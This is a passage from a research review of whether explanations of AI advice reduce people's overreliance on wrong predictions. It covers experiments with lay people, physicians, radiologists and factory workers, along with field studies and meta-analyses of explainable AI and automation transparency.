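Overreliance increased as the single session went on. In the fitted trend, people accepted about 47% of wrong predictions in the first block and 60% in the last, and they also spent less time on each biography. But splitting the work into ten short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance, and explanations did not reliably change it under either schedule. Participants found ten sessions annoying, so they may have become as impatient as people in the single session. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however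 long the sessions are. The experiment was too small to distinguish these possibilities.

Low stakes could matter as much as the number of tasks. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze studies. Effort seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

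Carelessness can account for an explanation's failure to protect people, because they can't find a mistake in a text they haven't read. It accounts less well for cases in which the content of an explanation makes people follow more wrong advice, though a careless person might still take a chart or a paragraph as a sign of competence. Online participants also aren't always careless. In the claim-checking experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 people never opened any. They had only eight claims to check and could open the evidence with one click.

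Some real jobs also involve long runs of similar cases and an aid that is usually right. A long series of experimental tasks is reasonably similar to screening hundreds of CVs or scans, although a small payment does little to reproduce the consequences of real decisions.

The best reason to expect different results outside these experiments is who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, whereas all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. But experts differ from online workers in both motivation and knowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters. In the one personnel-selection experiment that recruited human-resources employees, they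 followed wrong advice about as often as students did, despite their experience.

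## Studies of doctors and other professionals

Professionals usually know their work far better than online participants know an experimental task, so they may be better at noticing when an AI aid is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures for that version.

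### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

The lay participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

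Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people in both groups to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One showed only these, and the others also showed either a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. The table shows how the lay participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their answers without the AI.

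| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. The automation-induced loss was 14.6 points with the bare prediction and 21.1 with text, so text had a protective effect of −6.5 points. It still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

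(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = about 7.7 points

If these effects held for other aids, text explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than a prediction alone whenever the aid was right more than about 58% of the time.

The statistical evidence for that extra loss is weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. They write that text led to significantly more harm when the AI was wrong, but their test compares the gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. That gap was reliably wider with text than with the bare prediction (p = .035). When the AI was wrong, the difference between text and the bare prediction could be due to chance (p = .108). The study therefore gives fairly clear evidence that text made lay people follow the AI more, but weaker evidence of how much this hurt them when the AI was wrong.

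A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to list the reasons for it, without asking whether it was correct. For one irregular but harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, GPT-4V listed the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person has little way of knowing that some harmless moles have it too.

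Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the AI was wrong but they had rated its explanation highly, lay people's accuracy fell about 12 points more with text than with a heatmap (p = .033). In the chest X-ray experiment, accurate text with a wrong diagnosis posed a similar danger.

### Were the physicians resilient?

Working alone, the physicians put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by about 21 points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with text (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points with any display.

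Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. But wrong advice can't much lower the accuracy of people who are right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis, but would otherwise have made a different wrong one, is wrong either way, so the accuracy figures don't measure how much wrong advice the physicians accepted.

In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This may well happen in a clinic, but the physicians in this task usually had the wrong diagnosis in mind, so comparing it with the AI's would not have reliably caught errors. The physicians also saw only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history.

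The comparison between the groups is also uncertain. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that text, compared with the bare prediction, changed accuracy on error cases by −6 points for lay people (95% confidence interval −14 to +1) and +3 points for physicians (−9 to +15). These ranges overlap widely, so text may have harmed lay people and helped physicians, or it may have had much the same effect on both.

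Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a better test of expertise. They counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = .037), and about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = .005). But the task was open-ended, so this definition also includes people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gave another wrong one.

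The physicians' resistance may also depend on whether they see the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis first, and the other half saw the AI's first. Among physicians given text explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. This figure is very rough, because the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with only about 19 in each. The order made no reliable difference to final accuracy.

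Text made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the AI. This helps because a physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can send the patient to a dermatologist. When the AI was wrong, text made lay people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

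An earlier experiment gave clinicians a task they could do well alone, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

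Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows percentage-point changes from that baseline.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

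The heatmaps reduced the loss caused by the biased model by 2.3 points, or about a fifth, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, and the upper end is a little under two-thirds of the loss.

Many of these errors should have been visible. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

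This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the verification-cost account, since the fault was visible at a glance. Clinicians could also have rejected the advice and relied on their own judgement, which was right almost three-quarters of the time, but the heatmaps evidently did not lead many of them to do so. Jabbour's explanation, in the university's article, is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A bright patch on a collarbone is a warning only to someone who knows that the patch marks what the model relied on, and that a model relying on the collarbone can't be assessing the lungs.

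Clinicians also had little chance to work out what was wrong with the models, because they saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three from standard models. Someone who saw the same model highlight bones in many elderly patients might eventually recognise the pattern.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The clinicians in this experiment could review the AI's logic but mostly missed the problem.

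### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology task

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from an experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, along with another experiment in which 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

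Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a low score suggested a defect or lesion. Half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area. Because only 14% of the images showed a problem, Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a problem. The table also includes d′ and c, calculated from the group averages.

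| Group | Followed right predictions | Overruled wrong predictions | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 2.6 | −0.21 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 4.1 | −0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 0.9 | −0.45 |

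Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy in both groups but protected only the factory workers from wrong advice. Workers with heatmaps overruled about 10 percentage points more of the AI's wrong predictions than workers without them. The heatmaps made workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones but barely changed their general readiness to agree with the AI. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled about 7 percentage points fewer wrong predictions than radiologists without them. Senoner and colleagues do not report a test of that difference, so it may be due to chance, but it does not support their general conclusion that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

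The radiologists' improvement came from normal X-rays. With or without heatmaps, they caught 90.4% of the X-rays that had lesions. Based on the balanced accuracy figures, they correctly cleared about 68% of the normal X-rays with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap. The heatmaps seem to have reassured radiologists who would otherwise have suspected a lesion that wasn't there. Fewer false alarms can mean fewer unnecessary scans, but here, as in the vehicle task, the improvement came from making better use of correct advice.

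These results also rest on very few errors. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made five mistakes in each experiment, two misses and three false alarms. Factory workers overruled an average of 4.3 of the five with the score alone and 4.8 with the heatmap. Radiologists overruled an average of 2.9 and 2.5, respectively. Everyone in an experiment saw the same five errors, so a different set of images might have produced a different result.

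### Why circuit boards suit explanations

The factory task comes close to Fok and Weld's ideal of an answer that people can check quickly. The heatmap marked where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and workers could compare the board with a reference image. A worker could look at the marked spot and see whether it was dust that the AI had mistaken for a defect or a real defect, such as a missing component.

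The check also added no measurable time, as workers spent about five seconds on each image with or without the heatmap. This may explain why, contrary to the attention account, they kept using the heatmaps even though the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards (2.5%). The heatmap also pointed to a part of the image that the workers had to inspect anyway.

The marked spot on a chest X-ray is easy to find but hard to judge. A small shadow could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and the radiologists had no image of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with, so a heatmap could seem to confirm the AI's mistake.

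Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with online workers who had no experience inspecting circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. People apparently need little expertise to benefit from a heatmap when the fault is obvious once highlighted.

### Explanations that added little for specialists

Other studies of specialists have found smaller benefits or none. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where explaining an AI's advice has no effect on diagnosis or makes it worse. They found signs of it in two studies with simulated AI advice.

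In one study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with AI advice that was right 80% of the time, and half the scans came with a heatmap. In another, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant.

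The design of the second study may explain part of the paradox. There were more faulty explanations than wrong diagnoses, so at least some faulty explanations must have come with correct diagnoses, where they could only confuse readers. Readers had also seen the AI's diagnosis and given their own before they saw the explanation, so the study tested whether an explanation changes the mind of someone who has already considered the advice. This is a harder test than showing the advice and explanation together.

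Cabitza and colleagues found that readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice before making a diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. In the dermatology study, seeing the AI first made physicians more deferential. Both findings can hold if the AI is usually right, because deferring to it more can then raise accuracy across all cases.

Results from two other specialist groups also concern overall accuracy, so they don't show what explanations did when the AI was wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain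 scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a reliable further improvement.

### Errors outside the tool's view

Some errors occur because the aid lacks relevant information. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of error with CORONET, a real tool that helps decide whether cancer patients with COVID-19 need to stay in hospital. CORONET estimates how severe the COVID-19 is likely to become, but does not consider emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment.

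The researchers showed 23 healthcare professionals ten invented patient cases. For the first five, they saw CORONET's recommendation and score. For the other five, they also saw how the score compared with earlier patients' scores and how much each factor had contributed to it. Each set included one patient for whom CORONET's recommendation to send them home was wrong. One of these patients had kidney problems after chemotherapy and needed admission however the COVID-19 developed.

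A chart of contributing factors can't expose this mistake directly, because the tool's calculation may be sound for the factors it includes. The professional has to notice what is missing from the chart and know that it matters. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations seemed to reduce automation bias for some participants, but reinforced existing beliefs and increased overreliance for a sizeable group. The study had one wrong recommendation per condition, each for a different patient, so it can't show which effect is larger.

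The study does show that professionals' desire for explanations is little evidence that explanations protect them. Before using the tool, 21 of the 23 professionals said that an explanation of each recommendation was important. But the explanations did not reliably improve their trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the tool worked.

### What happens at work

Professionals often have information that the aid lacks, as the case of the patient with kidney problems illustrates. This can protect them from following wrong advice even when nobody explains the advice. Most experiments leave out this kind of information.

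*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline, found evidence of this. Staff who took calls about possible abuse or neglect decided which reports to investigate, with help from a score that estimated the risk to the child. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some cases. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could compare how staff responded to right and wrong ones.

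Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could consult other records, which probably helped them see that a score didn't fit the case. This is encouraging for an aid that gave its advice as a number, but it doesn't show that staff always made the right decision. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, and the correct score could also have misjudged the child's situation.

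Because the fault was an accident, the study has a strength that laboratory experiments lack. Staff had no reason to think researchers had planted errors, and their decisions affected real families. Accountability may have helped or hurt, because having to justify an override to a supervisor discourages people from rejecting advice on a whim but could also discourage them from rejecting wrong advice.

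Professionals at work can also ignore the aid, which experiments rarely allow. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and estimates of bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

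Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed a habit of questioning each result and relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions.

An aid that people ignore neither leads them into errors nor helps them. Experiments that make participants respond to every recommendation can miss this outcome, so they may overstate both how much an unexplained aid would harm and how much it would help in practice. The hospital study also suggests that people can question an opaque tool without an explanation if they have time and are in the habit of doing so. An explanation might make such questioning easier or make it seem unnecessary.

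Neither field study shows which of those possibilities is right, because neither randomly assigned staff to aids with or without explanations. The three hospital departments differed in their tools, tasks and routines, any of which could account for the difference in how radiologists worked. Fieldwork shows how people use an aid once it is part of their job, but the evidence on the effect of explanations still comes from experiments.

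### Expertise compared with explanation

Expertise protects people more than explanations do, judging by the size of the differences. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were about 26 points more accurate on the error cases than inexperienced ones. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms lowered inexperienced readers' scores by 40 points but did not lower those of the most experienced readers. By comparison, the estimated protective effects of explanations in this section range from about −7 points for the radiologists with lung heatmaps to about +10 for the factory workers.

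Comparing the effect of explanations with the effect of experience isn't entirely fair, because researchers can't randomly assign experience as they can explanations. Experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in ways other than what they have learned, and some of their advantage on cases where the AI was wrong would have existed without any AI.

Being a professional doesn't seem to be enough on its own to protect people from following wrong AI advice. Human-resources employees followed wrong advice on applicants about as often as students did, and GPT-4's written arguments swayed expert screeners of health-care proposals about as much as they swayed non-experts. People doing these tasks may get little reliable feedback on their judgements at work, whereas a radiologist may learn from a biopsy that a suspicious mark was harmless.

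Being able to get the particular case right without help seems to protect people from following wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues found that deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of this difference comes from how deference was measured, because anyone who could recognise one of the AI's two mistakes did not count as deferential. The difference still suggests that the people with the most to gain from an aid are often the least able to tell when it is wrong, which is an awkward problem for designers.

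Explanations could help with this problem only if people can use them without already knowing the answer. Novices could use the circuit-board heatmaps this way, and their performance improved almost as much as that of factory workers. The mole explanations required more knowledge, because a lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical still has to know how much asymmetry matters. For tasks like judging moles, training people or sending doubtful cases to a specialist seems more promising than explaining the AI's advice in more detail.

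## What the pooled studies show

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to measure a protective effect of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to get a more precise estimate. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers usually convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gap of 7.5 points.

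The results of meta-analyses from two research traditions look incompatible. A recent meta-analysis of explanations for AI predictions found almost no average gain, while a human-factors meta-analysis of transparent displays found an effect about ten times as large.

### Explanations of AI predictions

Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) pools 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured the share of two-option decisions that people got right. The comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations included about 7,700 people, and the comparisons of explained advice with no aid included about 4,600.

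| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no aid | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – explanations showing which features mattered | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
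| – explanations by similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – explanations of what would change the prediction | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If scores follow the normal curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with no aid about 64% of the time, but would outscore one with unexplained advice only about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit of explained advice seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

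The small gain from explanations may also partly reflect bias in the studies. Haag rated them with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Studies often lacked details about how researchers had assigned people to groups, or left more than a tenth of participants out of the analysis. The effect was larger in studies at higher risk of bias (p = .02). Only four studies had the worst rating, but without them the pooled effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. Haag also counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was having no published protocol, so a stricter rater would count fewer low-risk studies.

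The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49), although the intervals for two of the three types are too wide to show that all three work equally well. The types are defined by an explanation's form, which is a poor guide to whether a person can use it to check the answer. Heatmaps on circuit boards and chest X-rays are the same type, but in experiments by Senoner and colleagues, only the circuit board heatmaps helped people overrule wrong predictions. Haag draws a similar conclusion from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task.

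Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles in 2022, and their analysis shows how easily the two comparisons in the table can be confused. Short cites it as evidence that explanations improve performance. According to Haag, it found an overall benefit of explained advice, but the gain over unexplained advice was small and not statistically significant.

### Why 0.09 is not a protective effect

Haag's outcome is accuracy across all cases, so it combines the hit rate (H) and the correct rejection rate (C), weighted by the aid's reliability (r):

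change in overall accuracy = r × change in H + (1 − r) × change in C

Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points, so that 0.09 is a gain of 1.35 points, and the aid is right 75% of the time. Very different explanations could then produce the same gain:

| Invented explanation | Change in right advice accepted | Change in wrong advice rejected | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes errors | 0 | +5.4 points | +1.35 points |
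| Reassures | +1.8 points | 0 | +1.35 points |
| Persuades | +5 points | −9.6 points | +1.35 points |

The last row describes a plausible case. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written explanations in the melanoma task raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong.

Haag could not test whether the effect depended on the aid's accuracy or the validity of its explanations, because most studies did not report these or varied too little on them. The average effect of 0.09 could therefore include experiments in which explanations protected people and others in which they misled them.

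### Transparent displays for operators

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, separated routine work from moments when the automation failed, so their analysis comes closer to the question of what happens when AI advice is wrong. The table gives their standardised differences as reported in Short's snowfall thesis, which Wickens co-advised. It is worth checking these figures in the original chapter before relying on them.

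| Effect of more transparency on | Routine work | When the automation fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 | −0.99 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 | 0.81 |

The −0.44 is the closest result in either research tradition to a pooled protective effect, though it is less than half the size of the benefit in routine work. If error rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it would mean an error rate about 7 points lower when the automation fails.

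The estimate for errors is also hard to reconcile with the estimate for dependence. When a person chooses between two options, following wrong advice and making an error are the same event, so if transparency made people follow failing automation more often, their errors would also rise. The two estimates must therefore come at least partly from different experiments, or from tasks in which people can depend more on the automation and still make fewer errors.

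The overall figures suggest that the estimates for errors and dependence come from different experiments. If each overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the two columns beside it, failures account for only about 5% of the weight for errors but about a third for dependence. The encouraging estimate for errors during failures would then be based on very little data, and the worrying one for dependence on somewhat more. Neither estimate clearly shows whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice.

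### More cautious reviews

Human-factors researchers also disagree. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not rule out an average benefit, because ten studies with scattered results can be consistent with a wide range of effects. TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction, described a stronger conclusion when it announced a talk by Rajabiyazdi. According to its summary, Rajabiyazdi found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle", and different ways of making automation transparent had led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

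The review by van de Merwe and colleagues, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, is more positive. It covers 17 experiments, over half of them in military settings, and describes their results without pooling them. In six experiments, people responded to the automation's proposals. In five they supervised it and stepped in when necessary, and in the other six they only watched it. The reviewers found promising signs when people responded to proposals or supervised the automation.

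Among the exceptions Van de Merwe and colleagues found, operators who saw extra displays of what automation across a nuclear plant was doing detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information. This suggests that such displays can lead to errors of omission, perhaps by drawing attention away from the plant or making checks seem unnecessary.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti review 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, also without calculating a pooled effect. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They find designs that get people to check the advice themselves more promising.

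Two of their examples cover cases where the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps improved mammogram readings only when the AI was right, and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly. In another experiment, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four types of explanation, but the variety did not significantly improve their ability to detect wrong recommendations.

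The review includes many of the experiments already described, such as the maze, cognitive-forcing and mammography studies, so it is not an independent check on them. Romeo and Conti also selected studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, and left out conference papers, where much of the research on AI explanations appears. Their conclusion is the most relevant to wrong advice, but they do not estimate the size of the effect.

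### What the two traditions count as an explanation

The pooled analyses differ in what they count as explained advice. Haag included only explanations of the three types in the table. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the forms of transparency that Sargent and colleagues identified also included the raw data behind the advice, confidence ratings and instructions about how the algorithm works.

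An aid that shows its confidence counts as transparent in the human-factors analysis, but Haag put such aids in the unexplained group if they gave no other explanation. This difference makes the two averages hard to compare, but it probably doesn't explain why the human-factors average is larger. Confidence scores brought no overall benefit in the ship and vehicle experiments, so including results like these would lower that average.

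### Facts that the control group lacks

A more plausible cause is extra information about the task. A transparent display can show how the automation reached its decision, but it can also give people information about the situation that the control group doesn't have. For example, some of the drone displays in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues showed an aircraft's previous, present or projected flight path. Operators with that display might make fewer errors because they know where the aircraft is going, even if they are no better at judging the automation.

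In the online experiments, by contrast, both groups usually saw the same CV, biography or car, and the explanation only showed how the AI had used it. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from such an explanation. Real people might gain something, but a small average effect is unsurprising.

One experiment in the review by Romeo and Conti supports this account. Dikmen and Burns (2022) asked 40 students to evaluate loans with an AI's help and gave some of them knowledge about lending. Those students relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. The vehicle task is also consistent with this account. Its map already contains all the facts, and Gegoff and colleagues found that the fuller displays made no reliable difference when there was no recommendation.

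Information alone can't account for the advantage, because the extra displays in nuclear automation brought no clear benefit. But this reason is the easiest to test. Researchers could give the control group the same facts in a plain list, without showing how the aid used them, and see how much of the advantage remains.

### Practice, feedback and experimental design

People in human-factors experiments often train on the task and work through dozens of trials. In the vehicle task they learned the right answer each time, whereas people judging car prices never did. The reanalysis of 74 studies linked explanations to better results when people received such feedback. Feedback may well explain part of the gap, though neither Haag's subgroups nor the split between routine work and failures tests this explanation.

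Repeated trials may also enlarge the effect for a purely statistical reason. In many transparency experiments, each person uses both displays. Haag excluded these experiments because practice with one version of an aid can carry over to the next.

When each person uses both displays, researchers can standardise the result in two ways. Suppose accuracy rises by 4 points and people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing the rise by that standard deviation gives an effect of 0.4. If people's scores on the two displays have a correlation of 0.8, their individual changes have a standard deviation of only about 6.3 points, and dividing by that instead gives 0.63. A comparison of the two traditions would need to use the same divisor throughout.

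### Study quality and expertise

Weak studies could inflate the human-factors figures, as they seem to inflate Haag's. Van de Merwe and colleagues noticed differences in rigour among their 17 experiments, which had between 10 and 176 participants. Results vary more among small experiments, and journals may be more likely to publish the striking ones. But even Haag's high-risk studies averaged 0.28, far below the 1.02 for errors in routine work. Study quality alone could explain that difference only if the transparency experiments were much weaker than Haag's high-risk studies.

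Expertise is even less likely to be the reason. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without experience of the job, and only four used experts, despite human-factors research's reputation for studying pilots and plant operators. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people who know a field well also rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. A tradition with more experts should therefore find smaller effects from such explanations.

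The disagreement therefore seems most likely to come from differences in task information, along with practice and the choice of divisor. These would also explain why human-factors researchers disagree with one another, since a "transparent display" can be anything from a confidence score to a projected flight path.

### What a pooled analysis of error cases would need

None of these analyses gives a usable average for how much explanations protect people from wrong AI advice, and more studies of overall accuracy would not provide one. A meta-analysis of cases where the AI was wrong would need each experiment to report the following for every condition.

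| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many right and wrong recommendations people saw, and how many of each they accepted | Separates protection from better use of right advice |
| Accuracy on error cases, if there are more than two possible answers | People can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one |
| Accuracy without the aid on the same error cases | Shows how much the wrong advice cost people, and whether they had right answers to lose |
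| Results for each error case, as well as for each person | Five unusual mistakes can decide the result, however many people take part |
| Whether the explanation contained evidence of the mistake | Visible and hidden errors may have opposite effects that cancel out in an average |
| What the control group saw, what feedback people received and how much they knew about the task | Allows a test of the reasons why studies disagree |

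Some experiments already provide the first item. For example, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports hit rates and correct rejection rates separately.

Researchers could also calculate the correct rejection rate for some older studies. In a two-option task, they can work it out from the aid's reliability, people's overall accuracy and how often people followed the advice, as with the snowfall forecasts. This gives only an average, and a meta-analysis also needs to know how much individuals varied. Haag had to drop eight reports because the researchers did not supply a standard deviation even for overall accuracy. Future studies would avoid this problem if they published every decision and whether the advice was right.

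Pooling experiments would give a more precise estimate of how much explanations protect people. Suppose 100 people use an AI aid with explanations and another 100 use one without, and each person sees four wrong recommendations and follows about half of them. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the protective effect would be about 7 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as most of the effects found so far. Pooling ten such experiments would reduce it to a little over 2 points, provided they did not all use the same few wrong recommendations.
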